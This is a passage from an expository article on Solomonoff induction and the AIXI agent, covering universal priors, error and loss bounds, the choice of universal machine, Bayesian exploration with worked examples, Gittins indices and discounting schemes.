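where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ may generate. With probability 1, the predictor's probabilities therefore approach the true ones, although nobody has told it what kind of process it is watching. A predictor that faces a coin with a computable bias learns the bias, and one that faces weather with seasons learns the seasons.

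Dominance also gives a guarantee for sequences that no program can generate. If a predictor's penalty for each bit is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit, then on every sequence the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of any predictor $\nu$ in the mixture by at most $-\log w_\nu$. The mixture therefore predicts an uncomputable world well if some computable method does.

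### What this is worth to a decision maker

Good probabilities matter to an agent because it acts on them. Hutter's loss bound covers decisions, such as the daily choice between umbrella and sunglasses, that do not affect what comes next. Each decision brings a loss between 0 and 1, and each predictor chooses whatever minimises the loss it expects. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows $\mu$, and $L_\xi$ that of the universal predictor. Then

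$$0 \le L_\xi - L_\mu \le 2 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L_\mu \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}$$

again apart from constants. The extra loss grows at most with the square root of the unavoidable loss, so the extra loss per decision tends to zero. Hutter concludes that, if one ignores the cost of computing, this solves sequence prediction "in a universal way".

The bound is weak at first. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the weather, and somebody who knows the true probabilities loses 0.1 a day on average. Over the first thousand days, the bound allows the universal predictor to lose about 1,900 more, which is uninformative because nobody can lose more than 1,000 in that time. Over a million days, the universal predictor loses at most about 18,000 more, or 0.018 a day. Over a hundred million days, the bound on the extra loss falls below 0.002 a day.

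None of these totals determines when the errors occur. Hutter shows that after $n$ 1s in a row, the universal prior still gives a 0 a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, which is larger when $n$ has a short description. A universal predictor that has seen the sun rise every day would therefore think it more likely to fail to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on a nearby day whose number has no short description. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but finds it "not completely absurd", given that people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000.

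In other cases the bounds on total errors are far too pessimistic. If a sequence repeats one picture whose shortest program is a million bits long, the bound based on complexity allows about a million errors. A sharper bound depends only on the information about $\mu$ that is missing from the data so far, and it implies that the predictor makes only a few errors after seeing the picture once.

### Why some of the probability is missing

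Some programs stop producing output. Consider one that prints 1, 1, 1 and then runs forever in silence. Its weight counts towards $M(111)$, but not towards $M(1110)$ or $M(1111)$, so those two add up to less than $M(111)$. With a true probability distribution they would add up to exactly the same. The universal prior is only a **semimeasure**, which means that it satisfies

$$M(\text{empty string}) \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1)$$

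The silent programs are hard to leave out because, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, no algorithm can determine which programs compute full probability distributions. Solomonoff considered the mixture over computable distributions alone, which Hutter describes as "completely incomputable". In 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, avoided this problem by admitting the defective hypotheses too. A program can list the members of this larger class, and the mixture over all of them is itself a member.

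*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) defines the universal prior as a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below and that dominates, up to a constant factor, every other semimeasure that can be approximated this way. The paper relates this to the training of large language models, which selects the parameters that give the training text the highest probability.

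One can repair the defect by rescaling the probabilities of 0 and 1 at every step so that they sum to 1. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) explains that a Bayesian might insist on this because somebody whose probabilities do not sum to 1 may accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Alternatively, one can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an acting agent could mean death.

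### Approximation from below

No program can compute $M(x)$ exactly, but one can approach it. It runs all possible programs in turn, a few steps each, then starts again with more steps. Whenever it finds a minimal program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, it adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to its total. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. No one knows at any point how much is missing, because a short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print $x$ on the next step. Similarly, estimates of Kolmogorov complexity approach the true value from above, because a shorter program may still turn up.

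Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself, because a prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and the estimates of both numbers keep growing as the search finds more programs. Suppose the search has found programs with a total weight of 0.010 whose output begins with $x$, and 0.009 of this belongs to programs that continue with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.9. If the search next finds a program of weight 0.005 that continues with a 0, the estimate drops to 0.6, and later discoveries may raise it again. The predictions are therefore only **limit computable**, meaning that the estimates eventually settle but nobody can tell when they have.

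*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no method can approximate the predictions from below. If one existed, a program could print 1s until the rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed one half, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The predictor would then assign a probability above one half to a 1 before each of infinitely many 0s. Because the sequence is computable, this contradicts the convergence result.

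### The case that this settles the choice of prior

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, thanks to Solomonoff, one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". Part of their case is that the universal prior succeeds where older priors fail.

Laplace's rule, which gave $(d+1)/(d+2)$ for tomorrow's sunrise, cannot confirm the hypothesis that all ravens are black. After many black ravens, the next one is very likely to be black, but after $n$ black ravens the probability that the next $k$ are all black is only $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$. After a thousand black ravens, the probability that the next million are all black is about 0.001, and for an endless supply of ravens it is zero. The rule puts a uniform prior on the proportion of black ravens, so a proportion of exactly 100 per cent has zero weight. The universal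 prior gives the hypothesis a positive weight because it has a short program, so evidence can confirm it, just as three 1s raised the probability of "always 1" from 1/2 to 16/17.

Bayesians also have difficulty assigning a prior to a theory that somebody invents after seeing the data. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. Hutter replies that the universal mixture contains every computable theory from the start, with a weight that does not depend on when anyone thinks of it. A theory that fits the data only because its inventor copied the data into it needs a longer program, so it has a lower weight.

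Hutter also argues for the particular weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. If a short program can approximate an alternative set of weights from below, then that set gives no hypothesis $\nu$ a weight that exceeds $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by more than a constant factor. The error bounds under the alternative weights can therefore be better by at most a constant.

### The choice of machine

Everything so far depends on the machine $U$. Suppose that $U$ can simulate another universal machine $V$ with the help of a $c$-bit program. Any program for $V$ then runs on $U$ at the cost of $c$ extra bits, so

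$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_V(x)$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every string. If $c$ is 1,000 bits, changing the machine raises the bound on the total squared error by about 347, however long the sequence is. Hutter expects $c$ to be of reasonable size for natural machines.

The objection is that the constant can be arbitrarily large. For any string, there is a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. The complexities per bit that two fixed machines assign to a sequence converge as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg notes that for a fixed sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference "literally anything".

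Neth shows that the choice of machine can change a prediction. After ten 0s, one would like to predict another 0, because "0 forever" seems simpler than "ten 0s, then 1s". "0 forever" does have the shorter program on an ordinary machine, but "ten 0s, then 1s" has the shorter program on a machine Neth calls "gruesome". The name comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. If the gruesome machine needs 5 bits for "ten 0s, then 1s" and 20 bits for "0 forever", the odds between the two hypotheses after ten 0s are 32,768 to 1 in favour of a 1 coming next.

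The convergence results still hold for this machine. If the 0s continue, the predictor can give the next 0 a probability of one half or less no more than 20 times. But with another machine that limit could be 20 million, and nothing in the theory rules that machine out. The choice of machine matters more for an agent that acts, because a bad prior can ruin the agent before it has had time to learn.

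Defenders reply that the disagreement is temporary. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that, with probability 1 according to either prior, the two priors' predictions merge as data accumulate. But Sterkenburg reports that for any two universal priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Merging in the long run also gives no reason to expect that an emerald observed tomorrow will be green.

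Hutter concedes that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and proposes making the sequence long. If the predictor receives all of our scientific knowledge before the ten 0s, a difference of a few thousand bits between machines should matter little. This is a good reply if the machine is reasonable, but it does not exclude a machine built to favour the hypothesis that everything behaves as science has found until today and will behave differently from tomorrow. Excluding such a machine requires a criterion for which machines are natural. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) calls finding one the most important open problem on its list, and probably also the hardest.

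The universal prior thus still requires a choice, but of one machine instead of weights for infinitely many hypotheses. This is progress, because almost any machine a programmer would think of gives sensible results in the long run.

### Putnam's argument and a dilemma

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a universal inductive logic. Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he showed that no method can meet both requirements. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate its prediction for each next bit and then print a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. This produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

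Against the mixture of three hypotheses, a program following this recipe prints a 0 first, because the mixture gives a 1 a probability of 7/8. That 0 rules out every hypothesis except "fair coin", so both bits now have a probability of one half. If the program prints a 0 whenever there is a tie, it prints 0s forever. This sequence of 0s is the simplest one the mixture left out. Defeating a larger computable mixture would take a more complicated sequence, but such a sequence always exists.

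Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it is not computable. Defenders answer that one can use a computable approximation, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth argues that this conflicts with their answer about the choice of machine, which is that universal priors merge because they dominate each other. Computable approximations need not dominate each other. Each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Two people with different approximations may therefore disagree forever, and more shared evidence can increase their disagreement. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be the kind of assumption about the world that Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

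Sterkenburg goes further and concludes from Putnam's argument that there can be no universal prediction method. Levin's class does contain a best member, but it is hard to see why that class should count as all the possible methods of prediction. Anyone who uses the predictor must at some point stop approximating and state a probability. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's recipe defeats it; otherwise, nobody can carry out the procedure. If computability does not matter, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer Levin's semimeasures to the plain mixture over computable distributions, which has no missing probability to explain.

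### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. The derivation of convergence used dominance, which requires only that the true hypothesis has a positive weight, so any other positive weights would also have given a finite bound. Feeding the machine bits from a source other than a fair coin can also define exactly the same class of universal priors, and then a program's weight no longer depends simply on its length.

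Hutter's result about rival priors is a partial reply. The weights affect only the speed of convergence, and no computable rival improves on $2^{-K(\nu)}$ by more than a constant. But this reply still depends on the choice of machine, because a hypothesis with a short program on one machine may have a long one on another. In Sterkenburg's view, every predictor favours what is simple in some language, so the advice to prefer simplicity is empty until someone specifies the language.

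The remaining defence of the universal prior is that an ideal can guide people who cannot reach it. Solomonoff called the prior "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction, and Hutter points to practical methods that approximate it, such as compression programs and statistical rules that choose the model with the shortest total description. Sterkenburg acknowledges that philosophers also study ideals of rationality that no human could satisfy. But any computable method counts as an approximation to the universal prior, for a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation, so an instruction to approximate it does not distinguish good methods from bad ones. Sterkenburg thinks the instruction amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and would prefer researchers to examine which assumptions their methods make and what kind of data those assumptions suit.

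## How does a mixture of environments enter the expected-utility calculation?

To replace $\mu$ with a mixture $\xi$ in the Bellman recursion, Hutter needs a mixture that takes actions into account, because the agent's percepts may depend on everything it has done.

### A mixture that takes actions as inputs

For a candidate environment $\nu$, let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts in the history $h$ if the agent performs the actions in $h$. The mixture is again a weighted average:

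$$\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)$$

The Bellman recursion needs the probability of the next percept alone. This is $\xi(hae)$ divided by $\xi(h)$, and because $\nu(hae) = \nu(h)\,\nu(e \mid ha)$, it works out as

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e \mid ha), \qquad\text{where}\qquad w_\nu(h) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

The numbers $w_\nu(h)$ are the posterior weights. After one more action and percept they become

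$$w_\nu(hae) = w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid ha)}{\xi(e \mid ha)}$$

A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents demonstrations of this. An agent walks around a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, looking for a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 when the agent stands on its tile. Each candidate environment puts the dispenser on a different tile. If the agent visits a tile and receives no reward, Bayes' rule multiplies that tile's weight by 0.25 before rescaling, so weight shifts from the tiles the agent has visited to those it has not.

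Aslanides also points out that $\xi$ is itself an environment. It takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each percept, which is all the recursion requires.

### Why the agent's own actions do not shift the weights

The actions in $\nu(e \mid ha)$ are inputs, like the moves that a player types into a chess program. The vertical bar suggests a conditional probability derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts, but no such distribution exists. Leike renamed Hutter's "conditional" semimeasures "contextual" to prevent this misunderstanding.

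It would make no difference to the weights if one did give the actions probabilities. Suppose the agent follows a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi(h)$ be the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gave to the actions in $h$. The probability of the whole history in the environment $\nu$ is then $\pi(h)\,\nu(h)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w_\nu\,\pi(h)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\,\pi(h)\,\nu'(h)} = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

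The factor $\pi(h)$ cancels because it is the same for every candidate. Only percepts move the weights. An action matters indirectly, because it affects which percept comes next and so which candidates the agent can tell apart. (The cancellation assumes that no candidate is correlated with how the agent chooses, so whether an agent should ever treat its own actions as evidence is a separate question.)

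### The AIXI formula

With $\xi$ in place of $\mu$, the recursion is

$$V^*_\xi(ha) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r + V^*_\xi(hae)\,\bigr], \qquad V^*_\xi(h) = \max_a V^*_\xi(ha)$$

and the value is again zero after the last cycle. The agent takes an action with the highest $V^*_\xi(ha)$.

This defines an agent for any set of candidates and any weights. AIXI is the agent that results from the universal prior, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ and every candidate that a program can approximate from below. Hutter also writes it out directly in terms of programs. In cycle $k$, AIXI's action is

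$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax calculation that the informed agent uses, running from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. The actions $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$ and the percepts $e_1$ to $e_{k-1}$ are the agent's actual past, and the later ones are possibilities the agent considers. Each $r_i$ is the reward in the percept $e_i$. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program for it that reads one action at a time and prints a percept before reading the next. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$.

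The last sum is therefore the total weight of all programs that would have printed the percepts the agent has received and would then print the ones it is considering. AIXI learns because a program that gets any past percept wrong drops out of this sum permanently. Strictly, the agent should divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the past, but Hutter leaves out this divisor because it is the same for every action and so cannot change which one is best.

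The only things to choose in the formula are $U$, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and $m$. Hutter regards only the choice of $m$ as serious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the name AIXI more broadly, to any agent that uses a universal set of weights over this class of environments.

The unfolded formula can fail to maximise expected reward when some probability is missing. For example, suppose an action brings a reward of 1 and the percepts then stop with one cycle still to go. The action is worth 1 in the recursion but 0 in the unfolded formula, because no program prints a complete sequence of percepts up to cycle $m$, so the reward never enters the sum.

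### A risky action and a safe one

A mixture of two environments, A and B, each with weight 1/2, is enough to show how the agent behaves. The risky action always gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The safe action gives a reward of 0.6 in both.

With one cycle left, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the safe action is worth 0.6, so the agent takes the safe action.

With two cycles left, consider the risky action first. With probability 1/2 it pays 1. The weight of A then rises to 1, the agent takes the risky action again, and its total is 2. With probability 1/2 it pays 0. The weight of B then rises to 1, the agent switches to the safe action, and its total is 0.6. So

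$$V^*_\xi(\text{risky}) = 0.5 \times (1 + 1) + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.6) = 1.3$$

If the agent plays safe first, it receives 0.6 whichever candidate is true. The weights stay at 1/2, and it faces the one-cycle problem again:

$$V^*_\xi(\text{safe}) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$$

The agent tries the risky action. This lowers the expected reward in the first cycle from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises it in the second cycle from 0.6 to 0.8, because the agent will then know which action is better.

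The formula captures the benefit of exploration without referring to it explicitly, because the recursion evaluates the second cycle with the weights that the agent would have by then. An agent that updated its weights after every percept, but always planned as if its current weights were final, would value the risky action at 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and would choose the safe action in every cycle, however long it lived.

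The longer the future, the more the information is worth. Let $w$ be the weight of A and $n$ the number of cycles left. Trying the risky action and then reacting is worth $wn + 0.6(1-w)(n-1)$, while always playing safe is worth $0.6n$. The first is larger when

$$w > \frac{3}{2n+3}$$

With one cycle left, the risky action is worth trying only if A has a weight above 0.6. With two cycles left, the weight must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43, and with a hundred, about 0.015 is enough. If the agent is going to try the risky action at all, it should do so at once, because it then has more cycles in which to use what it learns.

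Under the universal prior, the number of remaining cycles needed to meet this condition depends on program length. Suppose A and B are the only candidates left and A's shortest program is $b$ bits longer than B's. The weight of A is then $1/(1 + 2^b)$, and the agent tries the risky action only if more than $1.5 \times 2^b$ cycles remain. This threshold is 12 cycles for a difference of three bits and 1,536 for ten, and it doubles with every further bit. An agent with fewer cycles left takes the safe action even if A is true, and it never learns which environment it is in because A and B predict the same reward for that action. The choice of universal machine can change $b$, so it can also determine whether the agent ever tries the risky action.

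### What the agent will not explore

Many practical methods add a separate incentive to explore. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a popular rule for choosing between slot machines. The rule adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln t / t_a}$ to each machine's average payout, where $t$ is the number of plays so far and $t_a$ is the number of times the player has tried that machine. The bonus grows while the player neglects a machine, so that machine gradually becomes attractive again.

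The mixture agent receives no bonus for trying something new. A third action in the example could give no reward and show the agent a random picture. If A and B give every picture the same probability, seeing one does not change the weights, and with two cycles left the action is worth 0 + 0.6. The agent will never choose it, although the picture is new every time. Aslanides ran agents that instead sought out percepts they considered improbable. In a maze with a source of random noise, they stayed at the source and stopped exploring.

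Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe AIXI's exploration as implicit for this reason. An exploratory action has a high value if the agent expects to earn more by using what it learns, and the agent stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. The Bayesian agent explores only when it calculates that doing so has the higher expected utility, but Leike warns against concluding that it only exploits what it already knows.

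### The value of a fixed policy is an average

The example has few enough policies to list the interesting ones:

| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Value under the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe, then risky | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Risky, then risky | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Risky, then risky if it paid and safe if not | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

In each row, the last number is the average of the two before it. This holds for every policy and every mixture. When the policy $\pi$ interacts with the environment $\nu$, a complete history $h$ has probability $\pi(h)\,\nu(h)$. Let $R(h)$ be the sum of the rewards in $h$. Then

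$$V^\pi_\xi = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\xi(h)\,R(h) = \sum_h \pi(h) \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,R(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_h \pi(h)\,\nu(h)\,R(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,V^\pi_\nu$$

The first step is the definition of value, the second inserts the definition of the mixture, and the third changes the order of summation. The same argument works from any later history onward, with the posterior weights:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

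The **linearity** of value means that maximising expected reward in the single environment $\xi$ is the same as maximising the weighted average of the rewards in all the candidate environments. Hutter stated this without proof in his 2005 book, and Leike later proved it.

### The best value is less than the average of the best values

An agent that knew its environment would take the risky action twice in A, earning 2, and the safe action twice in B, earning 1.2. It would earn 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6 on average, compared with 1.3 for the best policy for the mixture.

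The reason is that a single policy has to serve both candidates. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the mixture. By linearity,

$$V^*_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,V^{\pi^*}_\nu \le \sum_\nu w_\nu\,V^*_\nu$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^*$ can do no better in any environment than the best policy for that environment. The two sides are equal only if one policy is best in every environment with positive weight. Leike proves the same for any later history, again with posterior weights. The property is called **convexity**, because a graph of the best value against the weights never bends downwards.

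The difference between the two sides is the most that the agent should pay to learn which environment it is in. With two cycles left, it depends on the weight of A as follows:

| Weight of A | Always play safe | Try risky, then react | Average for informed agents | Worth of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 3/7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.54 | 0.34 |
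| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.06 |

Knowing the true environment is most valuable at 3/7, where the agent is indifferent between its two options, and adds little when the agent is already nearly sure. This knowledge never has negative value, because an agent that learns something for free can always ignore it.

With equal weights, the shortfall of 0.3 does not grow with time. The agent's only mistake is to try the risky action once in B, which loses 0.6 in reward and happens with probability 1/2. Over a hundred cycles its expected total reward is 79.7, against 80 for agents that know their environment. This holds only if the mistake does not affect later rewards. If trying the risky action in B also ended all later rewards, the agent could never recover the loss.

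The inequality also shows why the maximum over later actions has to stay outside the average over environments, just as a maximum has to stay outside the average over percepts that the agent has not yet seen. Putting the maximum inside would mean working out the best that could follow each first action in each candidate separately, then averaging the results. For the risky action this gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, which is correct. For the safe action it gives 0.5 × (0.6 + 1) + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.4, which is too high, because it assumes that the agent will know in the second cycle whether it is in A or B. An agent that planned like this would play safe in order to wait for information that never arrives.

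### Acting on the single most probable environment

Planning for only the candidate with the highest weight would be simpler, but it can lead to a worse action because the most probable environment may still be improbable. Suppose A has weight 0.4, and two other candidates, in both of which the risky action yields no reward, have weight 0.3 each. With one cycle left, an agent that acts on A alone takes the risky action, which has an expected reward of 0.4, and forgoes a certain reward of 0.6.

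The same rule can make an agent too cautious. Suppose B has weight 0.55, A has weight 0.45, and a hundred cycles remain. An agent that acts on B alone takes the safe action every cycle and receives a total reward of 60. It never gets evidence against B, because the safe action gives a reward of 0.6 in A as well. The mixture agent tries the risky action once, and its expected total reward is about 77.7.

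Aslanides tested an agent of this kind, which acts on the simplest environment that its percepts have not ruled out. It failed in mazes where the dispenser gave rewards at random, because no series of missing rewards strictly rules out a dispenser that gives one with probability 0.75. It did well in a maze without randomness where the dispenser was in an easy place. There it searched the tiles in order from the start, while a mixture agent with equal weights and a short planning range moved deeper into the maze before it had finished searching the tiles near the start. Aslanides attributes the mixture agent's behaviour to its equal weights, which made distant dispenser locations seem too likely, and expects the universal prior to combine the advantages of both agents.

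Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, also acts on one environment at a time, but draws it at random according to the current weights. In the two-cycle example, with a fresh draw each cycle, it earns 1.225 on average, which is more than always playing safe but less than the mixture agent's 1.3. It started slowly in Aslanides's maze, where none of 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 cycles.

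Kim and Lee use a mixture of rules that predict the agent's future return, instead of a mixture of environments. The weights therefore move towards rules that predict returns well, whether or not those rules describe the environment.

### The belief as part of the state

Planning with beliefs that will change is older than AIXI. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace it to the engineer Alexander Feldbaum's 1961 work on "dual control". When a machine's properties are partly unknown, its controller must both steer it and find out how it responds, and every action contributes to both tasks.

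The usual modern form is the **Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process**, which Michael Duff introduced in 2002. The agent knows which states exist but not the probabilities of moving between them. Duff's solution was to make the agent's belief $b$ about those probabilities part of the state. In the notation of the textbook Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^*(s',b') \Bigr]$$

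where $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen action $a$ lead from $s$ to $s'$.

Suppose the fisher in the pond example does not know how likely a low pond is to fill up if left alone for a day. The fisher's belief can consist of two counts, one for the days on which the pond filled and one for the days on which it did not, both starting at 1. The predicted probability of filling is the first count divided by their sum. It begins at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success, and returns to 1/2 if a failure follows. In the equation, waiting may still fill the pond, but it now also changes the counts on which the fisher's later decisions depend.

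*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) describes the approach as attractive because it makes exploring and exploiting parts of one quantity to maximise. The policy that maximises this quantity still earns less at first than the policy of an informed agent. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness, who should begin by braking a few times, even though this makes the first race slower.

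AIXI follows the same scheme with far fewer assumptions. It needs no separate entry for the belief, because the complete history determines every weight $w_\nu(h)$. The assumptions that AIXI drops reduce the fisher's calculations. A success followed by a failure leaves the same counts as the reverse order, so one calculation covers both. In AIXI's mixture, the order matters for some candidates, so the two histories have to stay separate. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call exact planning over all possible beliefs intractable for most problems, even when counts can stand in for the history.

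### Slot machines and the Gittins index

**Bandit problems** are an exception, in which a short rule replaces the planning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payout probabilities. The example of the risky and the safe action is a bandit problem with two arms. The agent could treat its beliefs about all the arms together as one state, but the number of such states grows exponentially with the number of arms.

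In 1979 the statistician John Gittins proved that the agent can instead calculate one number for each arm separately and always pull the arm with the highest. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the **Gittins index** of an arm is

$$G = \max_\tau \frac{\text{expected discounted reward from pulling the arm until } \tau}{\text{expected discounted number of pulls until } \tau}$$

where $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop that depends only on what the arm has paid so far.

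The safe arm always pays 0.6, so its index is 0.6. For the risky arm, the best rule is to pull once, stop if it pays 0, and continue forever if it pays 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, an endless run of pulls has a discounted length of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the expected discounted number of pulls is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the index is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

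The agent should therefore try the risky arm, although its expected payout on the next pull is only 0.5. The arm's index is higher, at 0.67, because the agent can abandon the arm after a bad result. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent ignores future payouts, so the index falls to 0.5 and the agent chooses the safe arm. The two arms are equally good at $\gamma = 1/3$.

In the bandit problem, a Bayesian puts a uniform prior on the unknown payout probability and maximises expected reward under it. Hutter sees AIXI as the same kind of solution on a larger scale. AIXI replaces the unknown probability with an unknown environment, and the uniform prior with the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

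The shortcut does not carry over to AIXI. Gittins's theorem requires each arm to stay unchanged while the agent pulls another. In the environments AIXI considers, any action may change what every other action will lead to later, so the agent cannot rate its actions separately and has to compare complete plans.

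## What utility is being maximised, and over how long a future?

To compare complete plans, an agent has to know where they end. AIXI's formula adds up rewards until a last cycle $m$, but the theory does not determine $m$. The formula also assumes that a sum of rewards can express any goal the agent is given.

### How much later rewards count

If the designer knows how many cycles the agent will run, the obvious choice is to set $m$ to that number and count every reward equally. Usually nobody knows the number in advance, partly because people run a system for longer if it performs well. Counting rewards equally also makes the agent indifferent to delay, so a reward in cycle 2 is worth no more than the same reward in cycle two million.

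The alternative is to give the reward in cycle $t$ a weight $d_t$ and maximise the expected sum of $d_t r_t$. If the weights have a finite sum, the agent doesn't need a last cycle. The recursion hardly changes. For an action $a$ in cycle $k$,

$$V^*_\mu(ha) = \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,d_k\,r + V^*_\mu(hae)\,\bigr]$$

Let $D_k = d_k + d_{k+1} + \ldots$ be the total weight of cycle $k$ and all later cycles. The **effective horizon** is the smallest number of cycles $h$ for which $D_{k+h} \le \tfrac12 D_k$, so the $h$ cycles starting with cycle $k$ carry at least half of that weight. The table compares five kinds of discounting. Its numbers are for a lifetime of 1,000 cycles, a window of 20 cycles and $\gamma = 0.95$.

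| Discounting | Weight of the reward in cycle $t$ | Effective horizon in cycle 10 | Effective horizon in cycle 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle $m$, then 0 | 496 | 51 |
| Moving window | 1 for the current cycle and the next 19, then 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | 14 | 14 |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | 10 | 900 |
| Complexity-based | $2^{-K(t)}$ | depends on the universal machine | depends on the universal machine |

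Geometric discounting suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability $\gamma$. It removes the fixed horizon $m$ but introduces another arbitrary time scale. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 cycles away is worth about 0.004. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) rejects any such limit for a universal agent, because any horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

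With near-harmonic weights, the effective horizon equals the agent's age. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds this appealing because people of age $k$ rarely plan for more than about the next $k$ years. Weights that decay slightly more slowly, $1/(t \ln^2 t)$, give a horizon of about $k^2$ at age $k$.

In 2003, Hutter was uncomfortable with limiting the horizon in advance and favoured weighting the reward in cycle $t$ by $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $t$. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function, and a designer who wants a greedier agent can still get one by making later rewards smaller. The weights fall unevenly. Cycle $2^{20}$ has a short description, so its reward gets more weight than the rewards in most neighbouring cycles. The weights are also uncomputable, and Leike's thesis excludes such weights by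 assumption.

Planning over a longer horizon takes more computation. Leike proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything from cycle $m$ onward changes the value of a policy by at most $D_m/D_k$ of the largest possible value. To keep this error below one per cent, a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ always has to plan 90 cycles ahead, while a near-harmonic agent in cycle 1,000 has to plan 99,000 cycles ahead.

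### A plan that the agent never carries out

A worse defect of the moving window is that it can make an agent postpone a reward forever. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, the prize is worth $1 - 1/t$ in cycle $t$, and the agent's window covers only the current cycle and the next. In cycle 2 it can have 1/2 immediately or 2/3 in cycle 3, so it waits. In cycle 3 it can have 2/3 immediately or 3/4 in cycle 4, so it waits again. In every cycle it plans to collect the prize in the next one, so it never receives any reward.

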